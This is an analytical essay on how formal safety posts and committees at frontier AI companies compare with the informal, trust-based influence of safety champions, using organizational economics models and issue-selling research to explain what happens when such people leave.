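# Formal Safety Roles and the Informal Influence of Safety Champions in AI Companies

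## What does a written safety role give its holder, and what does it leave to the person?

Companies that build advanced AI systems have set up posts and committees to keep severe risks in check. At one company, a designated officer has to approve decisions about new models. At another, a committee studies the test results and recommends what to do. Some of the caution inside these companies has instead come from individuals who could get a release delayed or a test repeated because decision-makers trusted them. One person can have both a formal role and this kind of trust, and then it is hard to tell from outside which one led to a decision. The difference starts to matter when that person leaves, because the company can give the post to a successor but has no obvious way to pass on the trust.

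OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained system, and a company deploys it by putting it to use among its own staff or releasing it to customers. Each of the three publishes a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with building a biological weapon, large automated cyberattacks, or a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The frameworks rely largely on thresholds. The company describes a dangerous level of capability, tests how close its models come to it, and sets stronger precautions for models that reach it. People in safety posts help judge whether a model has reached that level and whether the precautions are good enough.

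Formal authority is a right to decide, approve or advise that a written policy or an organization chart attaches to a post, such as an officer's right under a framework to approve releases. Informal influence is the ability to change decisions through trust, expertise, reputation and relationships. Suppose a researcher without formal authority tells the chief executive that the tests missed something, and the chief executive holds the release back for a month. The chief executive listened because of the researcher's standing, which is the credit a particular person has with colleagues and leaders. If the chief executive follows this researcher's advice nearly every time, the researcher also has real authority, which is effective control over what the company decides, whoever holds the formal right.

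A safety champion is someone who pushes for caution inside a company more than their job requires, and whom colleagues take seriously. The term doesn't imply that the champion is right, since a well-respected colleague can persuade a company to accept a useless delay. When a company refills a safety post, it appoints a successor with the same written powers.

### Office and person

In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished the authority of an office from the authority of a person. He argued that people accept commands as legitimate on three grounds: tradition, law and charisma. Under legal authority, people follow impersonal rules and obey an official only within the limits of the office. The official does not own the post, and its powers pass in full to the next official. Under charismatic authority, people obey a particular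 individual because they see exceptional qualities in that person, and the authority lasts only as long as they see them. Weber therefore treated succession as the critical moment for charismatic leadership, when followers try to make personal devotion permanent, for instance by attaching it to an office. His examples were prophets and war heroes, who are very different from a researcher with a good record of spotting flaws in safety tests, and "charisma" overstates what most safety champions have. But his test of whether authority passes automatically to the next holder still applies to them.

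*The Bases of Social Power* (1959), by the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, lists five kinds of power one person can have over another. Reward power and coercive power rest on the belief that someone can hand out benefits or penalties. Legitimate power rests on the belief that someone has a right to direct you. Expert power comes from a belief in someone's superior knowledge, and referent power from liking someone or wanting to be like them. A written policy can supply legitimate power directly, along with some reward and coercive power if the post controls money or approvals. It cannot supply expert or referent power, which depend on what colleagues think of the person. The paper also proposes that expert power is narrow, and that people who use it outside their field weaken it. If so, a respected specialist in biological weapons who starts making pronouncements about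 launch dates may lose some credibility on biology as well.

### Anthropic: an officer beside the chief executive

Of the three companies, Anthropic attaches the most to a single person. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, a "designated member of staff" serves as Responsible Scaling Officer and is responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer has six listed duties, and the list is open-ended:

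1. to propose updates to the policy as needed;
2. to approve relevant decisions on developing or deploying models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
3. to review major contracts, for instance with deployment partners, for consistency with the policy;
4. to oversee implementation, including the allocation of sufficient resources;
5. to receive and address reports of possible noncompliance;
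6. to make judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The second duty is the weightiest, and it works mainly through Risk Reports, which Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the state of its precautions. The company's specialists assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticize. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the officer, who together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors hears afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic who choose part of its board. Both must also explicitly approve the report, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument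 that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies already create.

On paper, the officer has the same authority as the chief executive over this decision. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, but read literally, it requires both to approve, so the officer could block a release by withholding consent. However, the officer works under the chief executive, and the policy has no rules on who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves, or who can remove them. The literal reading still seems better, but how much power it would give the officer in a real dispute depends on the two people involved.

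The officer can trigger a full external review of some Risk Reports without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic must obtain such a review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that outside readers could not tell whether they agree with its conclusions. The redactions count as significant if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that they are.

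Establishing that a model is highly capable is harder, and it shows how much can depend on the sixth duty. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly stems in large part from automated research. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. To apply this test, someone has to estimate what the pace would have been without AI's help and decide how much of the difference to attribute to automation. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

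Nine months later the company had to decide whether it had met the threshold. In a filing with the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026, it stated that it had, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In a safety document dated the day before, it had concluded that its newly released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it cautioned that this assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the filing concerns where the company's research is heading and the safety document concerns a single model. The policy is unclear on whether the company-wide finding makes any particular model "highly capable" and so brings an external review closer. Questions of that sort fall to the officer. The sentence Zinner quotes from the filing attributes the determination to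 the company, not to any person in it.

The right to propose changes is limited because the officer must propose them jointly with the chief executive. An officer who wants a stricter rule therefore needs the chief executive's support before the board can vote on it. The board approves changes in consultation with the Trust, which entitles the Trust to be heard but not to veto them. Still, the right is used often, and whoever drafts a major change sets the standard for later approvals. Five versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In the first, version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out in any case from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

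Under the fifth duty, staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic has evidently considered that a future officer might act improperly, because when a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must sit on the board.

### OpenAI: a group that recommends

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the work. OpenAI set up the committee as an independent body chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, and company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases.

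For each model within the framework's scope, the advisory group receives a Capabilities Report with the test results. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, the group also receives a Safeguards Report on the planned precautions. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the chair and the members, and may reappoint members when their one-year terms end. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

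The board committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. This power is strong on paper, but the board can use it only after leadership has decided, and only if the directors learn that there is something to object to.

The advisory group makes some decisions as well as giving advice. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a given capability could lead to severe harm. It makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. It also determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it has specified matching safeguards. Leaders might therefore find it more awkward to overrule the group's reading of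 the test results than to overrule its advice.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI announced that a model named Astra might have reached the Critical level in cyberattack ability. This came soon after a separate security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Both announcements attribute the decisions to "we" and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so an outsider cannot tell whether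 the group urged the pause, resisted the restart or did neither.

The August announcement gives one power to identifiable people. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These working teams have no seat on any committee, but during such an alert they have a firmer written mandate to stop an activity than the advisory group has to stop a release. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together, so this division of labor may change.

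OpenAI had already added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet new legal duties. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document as applying parts of it to particular regulations. Many people may propose updates to the new document: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight.

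A title on such a list reveals little about the size of the team behind it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The head of Preparedness would have the same written right to propose updates whatever the size of the team, or with no team at all.

### Google DeepMind and the law

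Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, called for "corporate governance bodies" to approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, and gave two Google DeepMind councils and one Google council as examples. No single officer had a role like the one at Anthropic. Such a council can continue after any member leaves, but outsiders have even less chance of learning whose view prevailed.

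California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow it, and to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking severe risks across the levels of the organization, and give the people responsible adequate resources. OpenAI responds to these requirements mostly by assigning responsibility to legal entities, with one subsidiary responsible for compliance in California and its Irish subsidiary for compliance in Europe. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it makes deployment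 decisions.

### Approving, advising, proposing and receiving reports

The written powers at Anthropic and OpenAI fall into four kinds.

| Power | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Risk Reports and the decisions that rest on them, jointly with the chief executive; interpretation of the policy | Threat models; whether a doubtful case falls under the framework; whether a model has crossed a threshold |
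| Advising | Review of major contracts | Safeguards and deployment for each covered model; longer-term safety investments |
| Proposing | Changes to the policy, jointly with the chief executive | Changes to the Frontier Governance Framework; recommendations on changes to the Preparedness Framework |
| Receiving reports | Complaints about possible breaches | Test results and descriptions of safeguards |

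Approving differs from advising in what happens when the holder does nothing. If a release requires the holder's approval, it waits until they give it. If the holder only advises, the release goes ahead unless they persuade leadership to stop it, and they have to do this each time. An approver can block a release even when leadership disagrees, at least for as long as they keep the post.

A right to propose has no effect until someone else agrees. Receiving reports doesn't settle anything either, but it may be more valuable than it appears. A person who learns early that a test went badly can choose what to tell the chief executive, when to do so and how to describe it. Organizational researchers call this issue selling, the effort of people below the top to win senior managers' attention for an issue and shape how they understand it. The advisory group is well placed to do this because it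 routinely receives technical evidence. Anthropic's officer has a different advantage, since complaints can reveal what official reports omit. Both roles provide information, but the people who hold them still have to use it to win senior managers' attention.

### What the texts leave out

Written safety roles guarantee limited access to the chief executive, and holders may bring further access of their own. Anthropic's officer must engage with the chief executive's judgment at the end of each Risk Report, but has no written right to regular meetings or to join the discussions where the company sets its plans. At OpenAI, the chief executive may designate someone else to decide, in which case the group's recommendation does not have to reach the chief executive. The first two holders of the Anthropic post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. They presumably did not need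 a written policy to get a conversation with the chief executive, but a successor hired from outside might.

The next gap is timing, because an objection is easiest to act on before a company has spent months training a model and promised it to customers. The frameworks do include some early steps. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and to testing some models at a checkpoint during development. Anthropic regularly briefs its Trust on model training. But the main formal steps come late. OpenAI's group gets its Capabilities Report before deployment, when the model is already finished or nearly finished. At Anthropic, a Risk Report may have to cover models the company has put to internal use since the last report, and discuss whether the decisions to use them still appear reasonable. Whether the officer hears of a plan before it is carried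 out depends on whether colleagues think to mention it, and people tend to mention things to someone whose reaction they find useful.

A written role also leaves the willingness to object to the person who holds it. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the advisory group that reviews their plans, and the seats come up for renewal every year. OpenAI's reason for this, to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, is plausible, but a member who wants another term has some reason to keep the leaders happy. The group must also strive to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible in ordinary cases but awkward when the right recommendation is to stop. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches, and it rules out contracts that would keep former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Neither promise clearly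 covers an officer who has reported nothing but has refused to approve a release. An officer with savings, other job offers and a strong reputation can more easily take the risk of refusing, but the role provides none of these.

Being believed may matter most, because the evidence is so often unclear. In practice both companies rely on overall judgment, so who reports a result can matter more than it would if a model had plainly failed a test with a fixed pass mark. At OpenAI, the finding on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects the "totality of available evidence", including how far to trust the tests. If a committee member looks at ambiguous results and says the model can probably do more than they show, leaders will give that more weight if the member has been right before or is known not to raise alarms lightly. OpenAI's leaders must consider the group's advice, and the company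 commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't have to disclose that leaders went against a recommendation.

A group without a veto can still get its way for years if leaders rely on it. Leaders might follow its advice on serious matters, and in return its members might object only on those matters. Economists would call this a relational contract, an informal understanding that both sides keep because the continuing relationship is worth more to them than what they would gain by breaking the understanding. A framework doesn't record it, so a new chair could easily violate it without knowing it existed.

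Caution can also come from outside the frameworks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards rules he would like to see in law, including work with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei has the formal authority to start such steps. He writes that the company hopes to formalize them over time. Until it does, they depend largely on the continued conviction of the people in charge, and a later chief executive could drop them without amending the policy.

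Finally, a company can follow its framework exactly and still not achieve the framework's purpose. Organizational researchers use the word decoupling for a lasting gap between an organization's policy and what its staff do, or between what they do and the intended result. Gaps between policy and practice are easier to detect. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic disclosed these small lapses itself and judged the added risk minimal. Failures to achieve the intended result are much harder to detect. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that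 the officer approved a Risk Report, but cannot check whether that officer would ever have refused.

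## Why can someone without the right to decide settle the outcome?

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) gives the standard economic account of how someone without the right to decide gains real authority. It starts from Weber's remark that officials can largely control a bureaucracy they don't own, and explains that control by differences in what people know. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she seldom gains by it if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

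### Two people and a decision

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who advises her. In an AI company they could be the chief executive and a safety adviser. They have at least three possible projects and can carry out one or none. The projects all look alike until someone investigates. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and some of the projects are bad enough that neither person wants to pick blindly. The decision then goes through three steps:

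1. Both investigate, separately. The chief executive's effort gives her a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser's effort gives him a probability e. Anyone who fails learns nothing, and each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last.
2. The adviser recommends the project he likes best, or admits that he doesn't know.
3. The chief executive decides. If she is informed, she picks her own favorite, whatever he recommended. If she isn't and he is, she takes his advice. If neither of them knows, they do nothing.

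The decision-maker takes her adviser's advice because their interests overlap. Aghion and Tirole measure the overlap with a number α, between 0 and 1. If her favorite project would bring her a profit of B, his favorite brings her αB on average. As long as α is above zero, she does better on average by following his advice than by doing nothing, even if she suspects she would have chosen a different project.

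The adviser therefore settles the matter when he is informed and the chief executive is not. He is informed with probability e, and she is uninformed with probability 1 − E. Since they investigate separately, the probability of both is (1 − E)e, which is his real authority. She settles the matter with probability E. With the remaining probability, (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows enough to choose and the default applies.

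### A change of adviser

In this example, with illustrative numbers, a chief executive has a 30% chance of understanding a given decision on her own. Her experienced adviser has an 80% chance, and his successor, who has the same written powers, has a 40% chance.

| Who or what settles the decision | Experienced adviser (E = 0.3, e = 0.8) | Successor (E = 0.3, e = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 30% | 30% |
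| Adviser | 56% | 28% |
| Default | 14% | 42% |

A successor who is just as clever may still know less, because colleagues don't yet bring him odd results or because he hasn't learned which tests tend to mislead. He may also know just as much and not be believed. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the recipient can check at once, from soft information, which the recipient can't. A failed test that anyone can rerun is hard information, and a feeling that the model can do more than the tests show is soft. In their basic model, the chief executive accepts both kinds. If she ignores soft warnings from people she doesn't know well, e has to stand for the chance that the adviser is both informed and believed. A successor who understands 80% of decisions but persuades her only half the time ends up at the same 28%.

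The table holds the chief executive's effort fixed, but she would probably adjust it. In the model, she investigates until the burden of gaining a little more certainty equals (1 − αe)B, her gain from knowing for herself instead of relying on him. A weaker adviser raises that gain. If α is 0.5 and the burden rises in proportion to E, a chief executive who chose E = 0.3 beside the experienced adviser would choose 0.4 beside the successor. The successor would then settle 24% of decisions and the default 36%. Her extra work makes up for part of the loss, but far more decisions still go to the default than the original 14%.

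An adviser also gains less from investigating when the chief executive is more likely to be informed and overrule him, so a chief executive who looks into everything discourages her advisers from doing so.

### If nobody knows

Aghion and Tirole assume that the default is to do nothing, which suits a company choosing among unexplored projects. The assumption fits less well when a company has a finished model and a launch date. The default is then to wait if safety staff must approve the release, but usually to launch if they only advise, as they do at OpenAI.

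Suppose a company plans 100 releases, 20 of them dangerous, and the chief executive and the adviser would both stop a dangerous release and allow a harmless one if they understood it. If the default is to launch, about three dangerous releases get through under the experienced adviser (14% of 20) and about eight under the successor (42% of 20). If the default is to wait, no dangerous release gets through under either adviser, but needless delays rise from about 11 of the 80 harmless releases under the experienced adviser to about 34 under the successor.

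A company that waits by default could look more cautious after it loses a good adviser, because it would hold back more releases. I don't expect this to last, because managers who see a third of their products stuck for no good reason will want to change the rule.

### How well the model fits

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) tested the model in a laboratory. Participants played principal or agent for money and chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of learning what the projects were worth. The principal could first hand the agent the right to decide. Behavior moved in the directions that Aghion and Tirole predict, but people also valued authority for its own sake. Principals gave it up in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have earned them more, and those who gave it up and were then overruled by the agent were less likely to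 do so again in the next round. Between 30% and 50% of the participants without the right to decide made no effort, though a little effort cost almost nothing. Some advisers with no formal say may therefore give up, and have less real authority than the formula suggests. A safety champion by definition does more than the post requires and so is presumably not one of them, but the champion's successor could be.

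A survey of company executives also supports this. In *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015) asked more than 1,000 chief executives and chief financial officers who makes their companies' main financial decisions. Chief executives delegated more when they needed others' input or had too much to do, and less when they had been in the job a long time or had a background in finance. Divisions also received more money if their managers had a good reputation. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish causation.

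The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's actions and found that they matched in 88% of cases. For new drugs, the agency eventually followed 97% of the votes in favor but only 67% of the votes against. Many of the approvals that followed a negative vote came years later, when new evidence may have appeared. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

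High agreement doesn't prove that the advisers had much influence, because, as Daval and colleagues point out, they may have predicted what the FDA was going to do anyway. In the worked example, the experienced adviser makes 80 recommendations per 100 decisions. If he and the chief executive have the same favorite half the time, her decision matches 68 of those recommendations, or 85%, but his advice settles only 56 of the 68. Aghion and Tirole add that advisers drop ideas they expect the boss to reject, so a low number of refusals can also mislead. And a committee has no influence on a question that nobody puts to it. The FDA held 18 committee meetings in 2021, down from 50 in 2012.

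### Borrowed authority

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who permanently gives the agent the right to decide. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that this can't happen inside a company, because the boss can always take a decision back and no court will enforce her promise to leave it to a subordinate. She can only lend the right through a relational contract, an informal agreement that lasts only while the continuing relationship is worth more to her than overruling the subordinate.

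Suppose a chief executive would make a one-time gain of 10 by launching against her adviser's advice. If she does, he will stop warning her about problems early, and she will lose a good working relationship worth 2 a year to her from next year on. At a discount rate of 10%, that relationship is worth 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 today, which is more than 10, so she leaves the decision to him. Now suppose she comes to expect that he will leave the company, while his judgment, the evidence and the written policy stay the same. She then discounts future years with him at 25%, so the relationship is worth only 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8, and she overrules him.

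Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, give the general condition. Let C be what the boss gets in each period if she keeps the understanding, D what she gets in the period when she breaks it, and P what she gets in each period afterwards. She keeps it if the discount rate r satisfies

r < (C − P) / (D − C).

Here C − P is 2 and D − C is 10, so the understanding holds at any rate below 20%. If her ordinary rate is 10%, a chance of a little over 8% each year that the adviser leaves raises it to 20%, and a 12% chance raises it to 25%, because 1.10 ÷ 0.88 = 1.25. An adviser can therefore lose influence well before resigning, just because the boss thinks a resignation is likely.

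The calculation changes if other people are watching. If the chief executive overruled him, several researchers who plan to stay might also become less open with her, and she would lose another 0.5 a year. Discounted at 10%, that adds 5 to the 8, and the total of 13 is again more than 10. An understanding that a whole team relies on can therefore survive one member's departure more easily than a private one.

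Temptations also vary in size. Gibbons and Henderson show that two sides can cooperate for a long time and then stop when an unusually large temptation arrives. If a rival is about to release a better model, launching now might be worth 30 to the chief executive, and even a secure relationship worth 20 won't stop her. Years of deference on ordinary releases are therefore weak evidence of what she would do with the biggest one.

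A successor has to rebuild the understanding, and Gibbons and Henderson divide that task into credibility, which means that the other side believes your promise, and clarity, which means that it understands what you promised. They argue that a newcomer might gain credibility at once, but that clarity usually takes time because nobody can write out all the cases in advance. The drug company Merck asked its researchers to behave almost like academics, and it took many years to work out what this meant in practice. Similarly, a chief executive may sincerely promise to listen to a new safety adviser "on serious matters", but the two may still disagree about which matters are serious.

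### More than two people

In real companies, several people have a say. If two executives can each settle a matter and each has a 30% chance of understanding it, the experienced adviser's share drops from 56% to 39% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8). But each executive may leave the work to the other, and if this halves their chances to 15%, the adviser's share rises to 58%. Aghion and Tirole conclude that adding decision-makers can either increase or reduce an adviser's influence. He may be able to play them off against each other, but he may also face a veto.

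The head of a product team also knows things that the chief executive doesn't, and gains real authority in the same way as safety staff when the chief executive is busy. Urgency has the same effect, because in the model a boss with little time is more likely to approve a proposal without checking it. A tight deadline therefore helps whoever proposes a launch. Competition between advisers has some advantages, though. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in management decisions, cites earlier work by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole, in which advocates give selective information but an opponent who can appeal keeps them in check.

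Advisers also have their own agendas. A safety researcher may fear a disaster more than the chief executive does, or may enjoy being the person everyone has to consult. Aghion and Tirole work out when such an adviser withholds early information that would help the chief executive investigate for herself. If he shares it, she is more likely to get her favorite project, which is worth a fraction β as much to him as his own favorite. But he is less likely to get his own, which he otherwise has a chance e of steering her to. He gains by sharing only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.8, the experienced adviser shares only if her favorite is worth more than 80% as much to him as his own. For his successor, with e = 0.4, the threshold is 40%. So the best-informed adviser can have the strongest reason to keep the chief executive dependent on him, which makes his departure more damaging.

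*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) shows that an adviser who disagrees somewhat with the principal may gather more information than a like-minded one, though his recommendations will be somewhat biased. The principal's best choice of adviser is the same whether she hands over the decision or only asks for a recommendation. In practice, leaders seem to care a good deal about agreement. Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen's survey of research on delegation, *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (2013), lists shared preferences, which studies measure by trust, among the factors that help explain delegation.

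### Outside pressure and cheap advice

Outside pressure can get a company to spend more on safety while giving its own experts less control over how the money is spent. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes a developer that makes concessions to worried staff up to some total cost. If the staff choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that reduce risk most for the money. A developer trying to satisfy regulators or the public will pick the concessions that satisfy them, which may be the ones that are easiest to explain or verify. An adviser can still use this pressure, but has to direct it towards useful safety measures.

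The most serious doubt is that advisers may win only when the company has little at stake. In the model, the chief executive investigates more when she has more at stake. Under the same assumptions as before, if a decision matters three times as much to her, E rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The share of decisions that the experienced adviser settles then falls from 56% to 8%, so he could settle most decisions in a year but almost none of the important ones.

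Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has described a hypothetical company like this, in which ten employees worry about AI systems that act against their developer's intentions and the leadership mostly doesn't. In his scenario, the ten have little political capital, so they can only introduce measures that need few resources and create little work for others. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, some commenters thought even this was too optimistic. One argued that almost every useful measure changes other people's work, with a partial exception for monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact. He also expected a well-chosen group of ten to achieve more than ten safety researchers picked at random.

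Frontier developers sometimes hold back models for safety reasons despite the expense. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release its new GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). But Amodei runs the company, so his pause is weak evidence of what an adviser without the right to decide could have achieved.

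## How do people below the top get leaders to act on an issue?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the chief executive is already considering a question and waiting for her adviser's recommendation. In practice, advisers often have to get her to consider the question first. A researcher who notices that a model gives more help with dangerous biology than the tests suggested can't settle what to do about it until someone senior agrees to spend time on it.

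*Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), by the organizational scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, explains how people win leaders' time. Leaders can think about only a fraction of the events and trends that could affect their company, and few issues are obviously important from the start. Leaders come to see an issue as important partly because somebody persuades them. Dutton and Ashford call this persuasion "issue selling" and treat it as voluntary, so a manager who sees a problem can decide to keep quiet.

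Someone who does speak up has to frame the issue by choosing which aspect to stress. The biology researcher could present the finding as a scientific puzzle or as a reason a government customer might leave. Dutton and Ashford expect leaders to pay more attention if they see a link to the organization's strategy. The researcher can also bundle the issue with another one. If leaders already want better protection against theft of the model, a single project could cover both problems. The biology work would then benefit from leaders' existing interest in security, but if they later cut the security project, they would probably cut the biology work too.

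The researcher also has to choose a channel and a time. In a private conversation, the chief executive can change her mind without an audience, but she can also more easily forget the issue. Raising it with allies in a formal meeting makes it harder to ignore, but more embarrassing if the meeting goes badly. An early request is easier to grant than one made just before a launch. Dutton and Ashford's paper was theoretical, and they and others later studied what managers do in practice.

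### Deciding whether to speak

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, asked middle managers what they consider before raising an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as good signs. Downsizing, uncertainty and fear of negative consequences put them off. In a separate study, the researchers asked about image risk, the chance that raising an issue will make a manager look bad. Managers thought much of this risk came from breaking the organization's norms for raising issues, raising them in a politically vulnerable way, and having a distant relationship with top management.

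If the managers are right, a newcomer takes a bigger risk than a trusted adviser in the same post by saying the same thing, and may reasonably wait for better evidence. The managers could be mistaken about how much trouble they would get into, but even a mistaken fear keeps people quiet.

People also take cues from their colleagues. In *Observed Issue Selling*, a study of 191 pairs of employees and supervisors, employees who had role models for issue selling were more willing to try it. Unusually for this field, the supervisors reported how much issue selling they had observed, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the sellers' own accounts.

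### What managers do, and what they need to know

In 2001, Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues published a study of 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital. The managers gave 82 accounts of trying, sometimes unsuccessfully, to direct top managers' attention to an issue. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes three types of moves from the study. Packaging moves included presenting the case as a business plan and connecting the issue to other goals. Involvement moves brought in peers and superiors, formally or informally. Process moves included studying the issue before raising it, going through formal channels, and judging when to persist.

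To make these moves well, the managers needed three kinds of knowledge about their organization. Relational knowledge included who could block a proposal and whom that person listened to. Normative knowledge was about how the organization expected people to argue, including which data counted and whether anyone could go over a manager's head. Strategic knowledge was about the organization's goals and plans. A newcomer can learn much of the strategy from documents and briefings, but learning who listens to whom probably takes longer because people seldom write it down.

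In *Tapping into Hospital Champions*, Pappas, Flaherty and Wooldridge (2004) found that among 89 mid-level health care professionals, those with more strategic knowledge did more to champion alternative ideas. Knowledge may have helped them do so, but the causation could also run the other way, because championing an idea gets people into meetings where they learn the strategy.

The 2001 study is limited because it covers one hospital and relies on accounts that managers gave after they knew how things had turned out. Someone whose proposal failed can easily remember the timing as bad, even if they would have called the same timing shrewd after a success.

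Ashford and James Detert later turned this research into advice. The University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* includes waiting for the right moment, finding allies, using the kinds of data leaders prefer, and suggesting specific fixes. Ashford reports that managers who use these tactics succeed more often than those who don't.

Some of this advice fits safety problems badly. A researcher may discover that a test is unreliable without knowing how to build a better one. If colleagues expect anyone who raises a problem to bring a solution, leaders may hear about that test late or never. Waiting for the right moment to raise a problem is also risky if it could cause harm in the meantime.

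### Before the formal meeting

Much of the selling happens before an issue reaches any official agenda. *The Construction of A Strategic Issue* (Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron, 2024) draws on interviews with 42 middle managers in nine sectors, from car making to theater. Sellers typically started by trying out fragments of their story on colleagues they felt close to, often over coffee. They asked hypothetical questions to get people's opinions and collect missing facts. They then turned to a wider circle, which could include their direct superiors and even customers. They assembled a coherent case only after these conversations, by linking the issue to other people's interests and the company's strategy and by finding a good illustration.

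In this early phase, the managers preferred to talk rather than write. If a spoken version was poorly received, there was no record of it for anyone to compare with a better one later. The lack of records also means that someone who reads only the minutes of the final meeting will miss most of the work and may credit whoever gave the presentation.

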